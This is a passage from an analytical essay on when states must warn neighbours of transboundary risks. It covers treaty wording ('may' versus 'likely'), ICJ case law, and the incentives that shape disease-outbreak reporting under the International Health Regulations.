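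Some duties in the Espoo Convention, however, depend on "may" rather than "likely". When a project meets the "likely" test, its home state must notify any party which it "considers may be an affected Party", so a state can be entitled to notice even if harm to it is only possible. If monitoring of a project later uncovers factors that "may result" in a significant impact, the state that finds them must inform the other immediately. Specialists also switch between the two words. UNECE's *Espoo Guidance*, for example, summarises the convention as applying when a planned activity "may cause" significant impacts.

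The Watercourses Convention uses "may" from the start and has no list of activities. But once a state gives notice of a project, it may not go ahead without the notified states' consent while they prepare their reply, unless the works are of the utmost urgency. They have six months to reply, or twelve if the evaluation is especially difficult for them. A government that gives notice of a harmless irrigation scheme therefore risks a delay of six months, which gives it a reason to decide that the scheme has no significant effect.

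The threshold is higher for emergencies on shared rivers, where the event must cause serious harm or pose an imminent threat of it. If a dam operator finds a crack that might spread and cause deadly flooding in the next country, the state has no duty to notify under the emergency article until the threat becomes imminent. Other articles might lead to an earlier warning, although they create no duty to warn. They require states to regularly exchange readily available data on the condition of the river, and they let a neighbour with reasonable grounds for worry demand consultations about the dam's safety.

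The Rio Declaration, adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference, contains both thresholds. Principle 17 requires an environmental impact assessment for activities that are "likely" to have a significant adverse impact, while Principle 19 requires notification of activities that "may" have one across a border. Read literally, these principles would require a state to notify its neighbour about some projects that it did not have to assess.

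### What readers take "may" and "likely" to mean

Psychologists and intelligence analysts have measured what people understand by words for likelihood. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, recalled that his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "a serious possibility". When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20 to about 80 per cent. In the online survey reported in Andrew and Michael Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), most people placed "a real possibility" between 20 and 80 per cent.

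People agree more about "likely", which most place above one half. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por showed volunteers sentences from the panel's reports. The volunteers' probability estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended.

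In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková found that people making predictions tended to use "can" for the most extreme outcome in a range, which seldom happens. Listeners took the same outcome to be fairly probable. An official who writes that a leak "can" reach the next country may therefore mean the worst case, while a colleague may think the official considers it fairly probable.

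Severity also changes how people read probability words. In *Communicating Environmental Risks* (2011), Adam Harris and Adam Corner described environmental events with the same probability words and varied only how bad the outcome would be. Participants took the words to mean a higher probability when the outcome was severe. If officials read a notification rule the same way, they might want a higher probability before notifying a possible disaster than before notifying a minor harm, when the threshold should be lower for a disaster. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were interpreting other people's statements and had no legal duty to apply or superior to answer to.

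### Probability and severity together

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) are the clearest attempt to combine the two. The Commission is a UN body of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law. Its articles do not bind states as a treaty would. The General Assembly took note of them, as their special rapporteur recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). The Commission's web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in July 2015, lists no treaty based on them. They matter mainly because lawyers and courts use them as a statement of the law.

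Article 2 defines the "risk of causing significant transboundary harm" to include either a high probability of significant harm or "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". According to the commentary, the threshold depends on the combined effect of how probable an accident is and how much harm it would cause. The commentary expressly excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is merely significant.

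An invented example shows why a rule needs both terms. Suppose that a state considers 1,000 riverside projects a year, of three kinds.

| Project | Number | Chance of harm abroad | Damage if it happens | Expected damage for each project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper mill | 10 | 60% | €10 million | €6 million |
| Large dam above a foreign city | 2 | 0.1% | €20 billion | €20 million |
| Boatyard | 988 | 0.1% | €10 million | €10,000 |

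A rule that covers only projects "likely" to cause harm produces ten notices, all for paper mills. It misses both dams, which account for about 36 per cent of the expected damage. A rule that covers every project that "may" cause harm produces 1,000 notices, and the two about dams are easy to miss among the 988 about boatyards. The Commission's definition produces twelve notices, which cover about 91 per cent of the expected damage. The Commission does not say that probability and damage should be multiplied, and multiplying them treats one disaster as no worse than many small losses with the same total, which many people would dispute. Giving disasters extra weight would strengthen the case for notifying the dams.

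The Commission also wanted the risk "taken objectively", as what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An operator therefore gains no advantage from underestimating the danger or failing to notice it. But harm that nobody could have foreseen does not prove that there was a risk. The assessment can change over time, and the commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

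The word "significant" narrows the definition only a little. According to the commentary, significant harm is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". It must have a real detrimental effect, measurable by objective standards, on things like health, industry, property or farming. The harm must also come from the physical consequences of an activity, because the Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and similar policies.

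### Whether "may" excludes anything

A common objection to "may" triggers is that they exclude nothing, because almost any dam, factory or fever may cause harm abroad with enough bad luck. A state would have to either take the word literally and notify everything, or choose what to notify by a standard that nobody else could see. The experiments support part of this objection, since people's readings of the same phrase differ by as much as 60 percentage points.

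The usual reply is that "may" is never the only condition. The rule also specifies how severe the harm must be, and often includes a list of activities or a set of criteria, all of which limit what must be notified. The strength of this reply depends on the treaty.

Requiring that the possible harm be serious keeps notifications few under the 1971 agreement, because very few incidents could lead to nuclear war. In the 1986 convention, the main limits are the list of nuclear facilities and activities and the requirement that a release be at least likely. The Watercourses Convention has no list, and its requirement of "significant" harm is a weak limit. If "significant" means little more than detectable, as in the Commission's definition, most large works on a shared river "may" have a significant adverse effect. The IHR fall somewhere in between. In the study of 175 past outbreaks, their four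 questions excluded some of the unimportant events, but well under half.

The Commission decided against a list of dangerous activities because it would probably leave some out and would soon be out of date as technology changed. It also thought that the risk usually depends on who carries out an activity, where and how, which a general list cannot capture. The closed list of diseases had a similar problem when SARS appeared, because SARS was not on it. Under Espoo, states can agree to extend the list, but the state that wants to build must consent.

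The objection therefore holds against a "may" trigger that also uses a weak word for severity, but not against one that names a grave harm, where lowering the required probability makes most sense.

### Who has to prove the risk

If two states disagree about whether an activity may cause harm, one of them has to show that it is right. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration does not mention proof, although the precautionary principle is often thought to settle who bears the burden. Principle 15 applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it bars states from using a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, notes that on one interpretation the principle shifts the burden of proof, so that the state that wants to act must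 show that its activity is safe.

The International Court of Justice (2010), the UN's court for disputes between states, rejected that reading in a case about two pulp mills. According to InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental law, the dispute began when Uruguay authorised one mill and the company Botnia built another on the bank of the River Uruguay, which forms the border with Argentina. A 1975 treaty required each side to notify a joint river commission of works liable to affect the river. Argentina argued that the treaty was precautionary, so Uruguay had to prove that the Botnia mill would not cause significant damage. The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010) records that Uruguay "strongly contests" this, on the ground that the treaty did not explicitly say so.

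The Court sided with Uruguay on this point. It held that a precautionary approach may be relevant to interpreting the treaty but does not for that reason reverse the burden of proof. A party that asserts a fact must still prove it, although the other party should cooperate by providing evidence it holds. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate, but that Argentina had not proved that the mill was causing harmful pollution. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, notes that the Court did not accept Argentina's argument that a procedural failure necessarily breaches the duty to prevent harm.

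*Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* states that both sides had invoked the principles of prevention and precaution, but that the Court, for reasons the judge could not understand, preferred not to dwell on them.

The argument for keeping the burden of proof where it is rests on predictability. Courts presume that states comply with their obligations, and a state can prepare its case better if it knows in advance what it has to prove. Those who favor reversing the burden argue that the state with the factory usually has the data, a concern that the duty to cooperate over evidence partly meets. But a reversal would make duties triggered when an activity "may" cause harm much harsher, because nobody can prove that a pulp mill cannot cause harm.

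A rule that applies when works "may" cause harm helps the complaining state without reversing the burden of proof, because it changes what that state has to prove. Under a rule about actual harm, Argentina must show that the river is polluted and that the mill polluted it. Under the "may" rule, it only needs to show that there was a risk when Uruguay approved the mill, which is much easier to establish from engineering plans.

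The Court's later decisions limit that advantage. In *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015) it described the duty under general international law in steps. A state must first find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. If so, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. Nicaragua had dredged a river on the border, and the Court found that the work carried no such risk, so Nicaragua did not have to carry out an assessment or notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica had built a road along the river, much of it close to the bank, and had breached its duty by not carrying out an assessment. Because there was no assessment, the Court saw no need to decide whether Costa Rica should also have notified Nicaragua.

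A state that does no assessment breaches the duty to assess, but because assessment comes first, it may never owe its neighbour a warning. The Commission's articles follow the same order, requiring notification under Article 8 if the assessment under Article 7 "indicates a risk".

In *Silala* (2022), Chile complained that Bolivia had not notified it of works on a small river flowing from Bolivia into Chile. Neither state was a party to the Watercourses Convention, so the Court applied customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. It held that a state must notify and consult the other state on the river about any planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm to that state, and it rejected Chile's claim. The Watercourses Convention uses the phrase "significant adverse effect" instead, and the Commission, which drafted the convention, had explained that it meant this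 to be a lower threshold than "significant harm". Judge Hilary Charlesworth and Bruno Simma, the judge Chile had appointed for the case, voted against rejecting the claim. In opinions attached to the judgment, they argued for a lower notification threshold than the majority's.

Their position seems stronger. A notice is meant to let the other state judge the risk for itself, but if it is due only when there is a risk of significant harm, the state planning the works has already made that judgement. The majority's reading is easier to apply, however, and it spares states from giving notice of minor works such as fish ponds.

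The Court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is closer to the Commission's definition. The Court treated the risk of significant harm as depending on both how probable or foreseeable the harm is and how severe it would be. It also held that states should not delay preventive measures because of scientific uncertainty. The opinion does not bind states as a judgment would, and it deals mainly with preventing harm, much less with warning others of it.

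The three parts of the burden of uncertainty therefore fall on different parties. The state where the activity takes place must investigate. In its commentary, the Commission notes that the operator normally carries out the assessment, but presumes that the state will accept responsibility for the conclusions. A state that complains in court must prove the risk. The Commission starts from the principle that the operator or its state pays for prevention. The neighbouring state contributes only if it wants more protection than the other state must provide.

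Before a dispute reaches court, the rules differ more.

| Treaty | What a worried neighbour must offer | What the other state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | No procedure if the other state has not notified | Consult if asked, then face arbitration or the Court unless it has opted out |
| Espoo Convention | A claim that it would be significantly affected by a listed project | Exchange enough information for a discussion, then accept an inquiry if they still disagree |
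| Watercourses Convention | "Reasonable grounds" and a documented explanation | Notify, or explain in writing why it need not, then negotiate |

The Watercourses Convention divides the work of justifying their positions most evenly between the two states. Both must give their reasons in writing, but neither has to prove its case conclusively. The planning state must also suspend the project for six months if the neighbour asks for this when requesting consultations, unless the two agree otherwise.

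### Settling a disputed likelihood

Of these treaties, only Espoo has a procedure designed for assessing how likely the harm is. If two states cannot agree whether a listed project is likely to have a significant impact across the border, either can submit the question to an inquiry commission. Each state appoints one scientific or technical expert, and these two choose a third, who presides. The president may not be a national or resident of either state, work for either, or have dealt with the matter before. The states normally split the expenses equally. The commission has two months to deliver its opinion and can extend that by up to two more. It must base the opinion on accepted scientific principles. The majority's view prevails, but the opinion must include any dissent.

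The commission can do its work even if one state does not cooperate. If a state fails to appoint its expert, UNECE's Executive Secretary eventually makes the appointment, and if a state fails to appear, the commission can finish without it. But a state that never appoints an expert can delay the commission for about six months, so the answer might take ten months if the commission also takes the longest period allowed for its opinion.

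The first inquiry took longer than that. Romania asked for a commission in 2004 because it feared that a shipping canal Ukraine was building in the Danube delta would damage wildlife and fisheries there. In July 2006 the commission concluded that the canal was likely to have significant adverse transboundary effects. By then Ukraine had gone ahead with the first phase. Under the convention the commission only "advises" on the likelihood, so even an earlier opinion could not have stopped the work.

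An inquiry commission has three advantages over a court. Scientists answer the scientific question, neither side carries a formal burden of proof, and a state can ask for an opinion before there is any harm. But the affected state still has to know about the project, and the procedure in its present form takes months, which is too slow for a radioactive release or an outbreak. A standing panel with members appointed in advance would avoid most of the delay in setting up a commission. It would not solve the problem in the ruthenium case, where the state in which the release probably happened denied that there was anything to investigate.

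## Who pays for false alarms and missed warnings

The country that notifies bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while other countries bear most of the losses from a missed warning. These losses determine the notification threshold, the lowest probability of serious harm at which notifying is worthwhile. A government that counts only its own losses sets a much higher threshold than the rest of the world would choose.

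### The threshold formula

Let *p* be the probability that an event is serious. If it is, a timely warning saves an amount *B* compared with silence. If it is not, the warning costs an amount *C* for nothing. Notifying is worthwhile when the expected saving, *p* × *B*, is larger than the expected waste, (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranging gives

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The threshold for notifying depends only on the ratio between the cost of a missed warning and the cost of a false alarm. If a missed warning costs 99 times as much, the threshold is a 1 per cent probability of harm.

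Suppose that a timely warning of a new infection saves the world 1,000 and a false alarm costs it 10. With these invented figures, a warning is worthwhile for the world if the probability that the threat is real exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. The state where the infection appears gains only 50 from a timely warning, because most of the people it protects live elsewhere, and loses 40 from a false alarm, through cancelled holidays and rejected exports. Its threshold is therefore 40/90, or about 44 per cent.

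A false alarm costs one state more than it costs the whole world because a tourist who cancels in one country often books in another, so part of the state's loss is somebody else's gain. Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, instead assume that both sides profit equally from trade, so that a restriction hurts the country that imposes it as much as its target. On that assumption, a false alarm costs the world 80 and its threshold rises to about 7 per cent, still far below 44 per cent.

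When the probability that an event is serious falls between the two thresholds, notifying is worthwhile for the world as a whole but not for the finances of the state where it occurs. This is the case if officials in state A give their pneumonia cluster a 15 per cent chance of being serious. Even an honest and careful official will stay silent if they count only domestic costs.

### When a true alarm costs the state as well

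The 44 per cent threshold is too low if other governments also restrict trade and travel after a true alarm, as they usually do. The state then bears the cost *c* every time it notifies, but gains *b* only if the event is real. It should therefore notify only when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is 80 per cent for a gain of 50 and a cost of 40. If the restrictions cost more than the warning saves at home, the state has no selfish reason to notify even an outbreak it is certain about.

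When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. Malani and Laxminarayan put the lost food sales and tourism at $790 million, far more than the epidemic cost Peru in health and productivity. An early warning can't save a country more than the epidemic's total damage at home, so on these figures Peru may have lost by reporting the outbreak.

Malani and Laxminarayan build their model around this choice. A country finds an outbreak that nobody else knows about. If it reports, WHO sends medical aid, which lowers the chance of an epidemic, and trading partners impose sanctions to keep the disease out. The country reports if the sanctions would harm it no more than the deaths that the aid is likely to prevent among its own people. In the basic version, a positive test is always right, so the country is certain it has an outbreak and reports if *c* is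 no larger than *b*. WHO decides on the aid and the trading partners decide on the sanctions, but they cannot coordinate.

The model and the 80 per cent threshold both depend on a state avoiding restrictions by concealing an outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan assume that nobody imposes sanctions once a full epidemic is under way, partly because punishing a country that has already lost many lives would be politically unattractive. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa counts against this, since more than forty countries restricted travel, nearly all of them after the outbreak had become a crisis. Let *q* be the chance that a concealed outbreak is discovered and brings the same restrictions. The threshold becomes *c* / (*b* + *q* × *c*). If half of concealed outbreaks are discovered, the state in the example should notify at 57 per cent instead of 80. If all of them are, the threshold returns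 to 44 per cent, because notifying then brings extra restrictions only when the alarm is false.

### Restrictions after notified outbreaks

South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus to WHO on 24 November 2021. WHO named it Omicron, and within days the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. Health Policy Watch's *Omicron Travel Bans Violate International Health Rules* reports that WHO counted 56 countries with such restrictions. It also cites a survey by the tourism industry's own associations, in which more than 600 South African businesses had lost over $63 million in cancelled bookings in about a week. The survey does not separate cancellations caused by the bans from those made by travellers who were afraid of the variant.

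South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the Omicron travel bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing (quoted in Quartz, *Omicron travel bans penalize South Africa for being transparent*). WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, agreed, saying that the current system "disincentivises countries from alerting others" (South China Morning Post, *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre*).

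The bans also achieved little. The Center for Global Development's *The Updated International Health Regulations Need Better Rules for Travel Restrictions* points out that the variant was in Europe before South African doctors reported it, and that 25 countries had found cases by 2 December, only three of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The American ban took effect three days after it was announced and exempted American citizens.

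The response to Omicron had precedents. In 1965, 33 countries responded to cholera in Asia with measures stricter than the rules of the time allowed. In *Provoking Barriers*, Worsnop (2017) counted 47 states that imposed trade or travel barriers during the 2009 influenza pandemic against WHO's advice, and more than 40 during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, close to a quarter of all states each time.

Worsnop also found that only two states imposed barriers before the Director-General declared Ebola a PHEIC, and that the largest number did so in the two weeks after. This held after she controlled for the outbreak's severity and media attention. Her evidence concerns one epidemic, and it is hard to separate the effect of a declaration from that of the alarming news that prompts it. If she is right, notification harms a state less than the declaration that may follow. That is some reassurance for a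 ministry unsure about a cluster, since most notified events never lead to a declaration. Omicron is a counterexample, because the COVID-19 emergency had been in force since January 2020 and the bans directly followed South Africa's report.

The Ebola epidemic of 2026 fits Worsnop's pattern better. MyJoyOnline's *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises* reports that Jordan and Bahrain suspended entry for travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda on 19 May, two days after the Director-General declared a PHEIC. The United States, Canada and the Bahamas barred people from the two countries soon afterwards. Tedros visited an isolation centre in Kampala on 8 June and called the restrictions on Uganda unnecessary, since it was reporting openly and they mainly hurt its economy (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026). By then Uganda had closed its own border with Congo to most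 travellers for four weeks.

Governments that closed their borders could point to how serious the epidemic became. According to WHO (2026), it had caused more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. Those figures show that the danger was real, but not whether the bans reduced it.

### Do restrictions keep states silent?

A state that expects restrictions may still notify, as South Africa and Uganda did. Governments may act out of duty, or because they expect the news to come out anyway, and a calculation of *c* and *b* leaves out both motives.

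Some states, however, have admitted to the motive. *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases* (2000) records that countries that failed to report listed diseases under the old rules justified this by pointing to the losses of countries that had reported earlier. Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) tests the idea with data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. It finds that unwillingness as well as inability delayed reports, and concludes that better surveillance alone may not be enough.

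Meningitis in Africa provides the most informative test because the incentives to report it changed twice. Saudi Arabia required all pilgrims to be vaccinated after an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The vaccine cost $55, more than many pilgrims could afford, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries known to have the disease. A government that reported meningitis could therefore make the journey harder for its own citizens. In 1996, an international group began to reward reporting by supplying subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

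Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, compared how many of 54 African countries reported any meningitis before, between and after these changes. Relative to the earlier trend, an additional 5 per cent of countries stopped reporting each year under the Hajj rule, and about 6 per cent more reported each year once the vaccine was available. Measles reporting, which neither change affected, showed no similar shifts. Reporting fell most steeply outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a long history of large epidemics. Countries outside the belt could stop reporting without attracting attention because, unlike those in it, they could plausibly claim to have no meningitis.

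The evidence that the Hajj rule reduced reporting is weaker than the evidence that the vaccine supply increased it. When Laxminarayan and colleagues used measles as a control, the estimated effect of the Hajj rule shrank by about a third and was only marginally significant, while the effect of the vaccine supply held up. The group that supplied the vaccine also introduced a standard way of reporting, which could explain part of the increase, though that should have helped the belt most and the increase was larger outside it. Laxminarayan and colleagues warn that a study of this kind cannot prove cause. It is still better evidence than complaints from ministers, and it suggests that rewarding countries for notifying may work at least as well as removing a penalty.

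Officials who do the reporting put more weight on practical obstacles. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 field epidemiologists for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Half said that a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier, although economic and reputational worries also came up in the survey and the interviews. Most respondents worked below the national level, where officials are more likely to be short of staff than to worry about exports. The sample is small, and training programmes chose whether to pass the survey on.

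Packer and colleagues asked National Focal Points, who are closer to the decision to notify WHO, what affected the timing of their notifications. Tourism or trade mattered to 33 per cent, and public image to 40 per cent. More were worried about how WHO would use the information, for example by passing it to other countries (53 per cent), and about confidentiality (45 per cent). These concerns probably overlap, since the obvious reason to fear WHO sharing a report is how other governments will respond. Over 35 per cent said that officials in other ministries had to clear their notifications. A health official who is willing to notify may therefore still need the consent of an official responsible for protecting exports.

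Domestic reporting seems to work somewhat better than these worries suggest. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) examined 148 outbreaks and found that 75 per cent met the target of notifying public health authorities within one day. But those reports went to a country's own authorities, and such reports bring no travel bans.

Theorists and officials also disagree about whether all restrictions are harmful, partly because they mean different restrictions. Tedros said in May 2026 that travel restrictions could discourage openness, as Tasamba (2026) reports in *World Health Organization chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola*. Restrictions that fall only on countries that report do discourage reporting. But Malani and Laxminarayan found that restrictions on countries that have reported *nothing* encourage it, because a country that already suffers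 them has less to lose by reporting. Suppose that trading partners suspect a hidden outbreak and impose restrictions that cost the silent state 15. Reporting then adds only 25 to its losses, and its threshold falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Something like this happened in 2026, when the American, Canadian, Bahamian and Bahraini bans also covered South Sudan, although the confirmed cases were in Congo and Uganda.

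Better tests can also backfire in the model. If a report rests on an unreliable test, trading partners doubt it and respond moderately. If the test is nearly always right, they respond strongly to a report and relax when there is none, so a country loses more by reporting than by staying silent. It may then report less and invest less in looking for outbreaks. *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* (2011), the published version of the model, treats rumours and other informal surveillance as less likely to discourage disclosure. Nobody seems to have shown this effect of better tests in real data, and it seems unlikely to outweigh the benefit of finding outbreaks sooner. Still, South Africa's complaint in 2021 was the one the model predicts.

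### Article 43 and its weak record

The IHR contain a rule against excessive restrictions. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) traces the bargain behind it to the first international sanitary conference, in 1851, and to the idea that states report disease early and in return limit the harm their health measures do to trade.

Article 43 lets a state go further than WHO recommends, but its measures must not be more restrictive than reasonably available alternatives. If it refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must send WHO its public health reasons and the relevant science within 48 hours of acting. WHO may then ask it to reconsider.

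Notifying would do a country less harm if other states obeyed these rules, but they often have not. *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* describes governments reflexively imposing travel bans during COVID-19 without giving a public health justification, despite WHO's continued opposition. Botswana's ambassador, speaking for 47 African states in 2021, said that the countries that had banned southern African travellers had not followed the Article 43 procedure.

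Worsnop explains the failure by distinguishing two kinds of government. Some do not know which measures work, and WHO's advice is enough for them. Others know that restrictions are generally a bad idea but face voters or allies who want the border closed immediately. Advice does not change their position, because they face almost no penalty for ignoring it. WHO can publicly name states that impose excessive measures, but it did not use this power in 2009 or 2014, and it depends on the same states for money and cooperation. Affected countries did not retaliate either. The United States warned governments that had banned its pork in 2009, but Worsnop found no evidence that it punished any of them.

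She also writes that the 2005 text has no mechanism for challenging another state's measures, which is a slight overstatement, because Article 56 provides for negotiation, and for arbitration where both states accept it. These procedures make no practical difference to a tourist industry that loses its season in a week.

Some restrictions work, so a stricter ban on them would be the wrong remedy. Vietnam, Taiwan and New Zealand combined early border closures with long quarantine for all arrivals, and by the start of June 2021 they had reported 197 COVID-19 deaths between them. The Center for Global Development therefore proposes a rule borrowed from trade law. A state could restrict everyone or no one, unless WHO approved measures against particular countries, and every restriction would need an expiry date. A government that had to stop its own citizens and its main trading partners would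 think harder before acting, and the country that gave the warning would not suffer alone.

The proposal works better for a virus that has already spread widely than for one with a known centre. It would make little sense for Jordan to close its airports to the whole world over Ebola in eastern Congo, so in that case the proposal's success would depend on how quickly WHO decided and whether governments under pressure waited for it to do so.

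### Other ways to move the cost

The invented state that gains 50 from a true warning and loses 40 whenever it notifies is a convenient way to compare the remedies.

| Change | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Expected penalty of 30 for silence about a real event | 40 / (50 + 30) | 50% |
| Restrictions half as costly, or a fund that repays half the loss | 20 / 50 | 40% |
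| Aid worth 50 if the event is real | 40 / (50 + 50) | 40% |
| Confidential first report that costs 2, with restrictions only if the event is real | 2 / (50 − 40) | 20% |

Compensation is the most direct remedy, and many governments already compensate their own farmers for animals culled in an outbreak. Between states, it is harder to decide how much to pay. If a fund repaid the full loss after every false alarm, the state in the example would lose nothing when it was wrong and still gain 10 when it was right, so it should report every suspected outbreak, however weak the evidence. Partial payment avoids this. Losses are also hard to verify, since a tourism ministry can easily blame a poor season on a health notice.

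Aid that depends on notifying avoids part of this problem, because a country gets no vaccine for a false alarm. Malani and Laxminarayan doubted that WHO could use aid strategically, since after a report it would send whatever help was worthwhile anyway, and a threat to withhold help would not be credible. The meningitis results suggest that a stockpile with conditions published in advance could get round this, because a ministry can rely on them when deciding whether to report. Countries can also bargain for rewards, as Indonesia did in 2008 when it made access to vaccines a condition of sharing its bird flu samples.

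**Confidential first reports** lower the threshold more than any other single change in the table, because they separate false alarms from true ones. A state that turns out to be wrong pays only for its tests. Article 11 of the IHR, which limits what WHO passes on, already works roughly like this. The drawback is that most of the world's gain of 1,000 comes from other countries acting on the warning, so the warning is worth less the longer WHO keeps it secret. The promise of confidentiality also does not fully reassure focal points, 45 per cent of whom worry about it.

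**No-admission clauses** state that a notification is not an admission of fault. Under US rules on medical devices, a manufacturer's report is not necessarily an admission that its device caused the harm. The European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity provides that notifying does not in itself increase a company's liability. These clauses help when the notifier fears a lawsuit. Tourists and importers may cancel whether or not anyone admits fault, so such a clause would not have helped South Africa.

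**Penalties for silence** increase a state's expected loss from not notifying. The IHR impose none, apart from the embarrassment of exposure. Penalties must also be large to matter, because the state multiplies them by the chance of being caught. If outsiders discover half of all concealed events, an expected penalty of 30 requires an actual penalty of 60. Lowering the state's threshold to the world's 1 per cent through penalties alone would require an expected penalty of about 3,950, nearly a hundred times the cost of the restrictions, and no group of states would agree to that.

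Several modest changes do better in combination. If first reports are confidential, restrictions cost half as much and aid is worth 50, the threshold for notifying is 2/80, or 2.5 per cent. The danger is that states would then notify very often.

### What the receiver sees

Suppose that health ministries receive 1,000 suspicious signals in a year and that ten of them (1 per cent) are the start of something serious. The ministries notify WHO of nine of those ten (90 per cent) and 198 of the 990 harmless ones (20 per cent). About 4 per cent of the 207 notices WHO receives are real.

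This apparent failure comes mostly from the rarity of real events, not from bad judgement by the ministries, which dismissed four out of five harmless signals. If they applied a stricter standard and notified only 5 per cent of the harmless signals and 60 per cent of the real ones, WHO would receive about 56 notices, of which 11 per cent would be real. It would have far fewer false alarms to check, but three more serious outbreaks would go unreported.

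On the figures for the world as a whole, the looser standard is better. It adds about 149 false alarms at a cost of 10 each, or roughly 1,490, but also adds three true warnings worth 1,000 each. The standards should be compared by the number of extra false alarms per extra true warning, not by the average quality of the notices. Here that number is about 50, and up to 100 would be worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that somebody reads every notice properly. If WHO could examine only 100 notices and picked them at random, it would find about four of the nine real ones under the looser standard and all six under the stricter one. The looser standard finds more real ones only if WHO can examine more than about 138 of the 207 notices.

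### Crying wolf

Banks are the best-studied example of over-reporting. They must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, and regulators fine them if they miss one. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, examines what happens as the fines grow.

A bank in his model monitors its transactions and judges how suspicious each one is. The government cannot see that judgement, only whether the bank filed a report, and it uses the reports to choose whom to investigate. With no fines, the bank has little reason to file. With moderate fines, it reports the transactions that worry it most, and the reports are useful. With very high fines, it reports anything that might conceivably turn out badly. In the extreme case it reports everything. Nobody has lied, but the government knows no more than if the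 bank had reported nothing, because the reports no longer show which transactions the bank found most suspicious.

Takáts argued that American experience was consistent with the model, and he recommended lower fines together with a fee for each report, so that banks would think before filing. The number of reports has grown since, and the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in its 2023 financial year. In a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for them, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4 per cent of its reports. That figure is a poor measure of how many reports were useful, because the banks would like fewer duties and a report that prompts no call may still help an investigator who searches the database years later. It does show how little feedback a bank gets on whether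 its threshold for reporting is sensible.

The comparison between banks and states is limited because their incentives differ. A bank risks little by filing a suspicious activity report, since the report is confidential and the law protects the bank from being sued over it. If it fails to file, it can face a large fine. Notifying under the IHR can do a state severe damage, and there is no fine for staying silent. Over-reporting is therefore a weak objection to the present rules on disease. It would become a stronger one if reformers combined confidential reports, full compensation and heavy penalties, which would give health ministries roughly the same incentives as banks.

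WHO also already sifts through about 7,000 signals of possible outbreaks in a typical month, by its own account. About 300 of them need follow-up and about 30 need a field investigation. Most come from news reports, rumours and other informal sources rather than notifications, and WHO staff must sort them whether or not governments report anything. If all 196 parties reported at the rate the United States did from 2007 to 2011, they would add about 90 reports a month to WHO's secure site. Even several times that number would be small next to 7,000 signals, and a notice from a ministry that has already looked into an event deserves more attention than a rumour.

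The danger is greater for a receiver without such staff, such as a small health ministry at the end of WHO's distribution list, which may learn to ignore warnings because the harm nearly always fails to occur. Sorting notices before forwarding them helps. Asking the notifying state how likely it thinks serious harm is would also help, because it would preserve the judgement that is lost when the banks in Takáts's model report everything. A state that feared blame might mark every notice as grave, so a grading system would have to avoid penalising honest low estimates that turned out wrong.

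An overloaded receiver can raise its threshold or hire more people. In the example with room for only 100 notices, examining the other 107 would recover nearly five real warnings, worth about 4,650. That is worth doing unless each examination costs more than about 43, over four times the assumed cost of an entire false alarm. Hiring is therefore usually cheaper than raising the threshold. The extra staff need to be in place before the outbreak, however, because epidemiologists can't be trained in the week the notices arrive.

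## When the clock starts and how assessment causes delay

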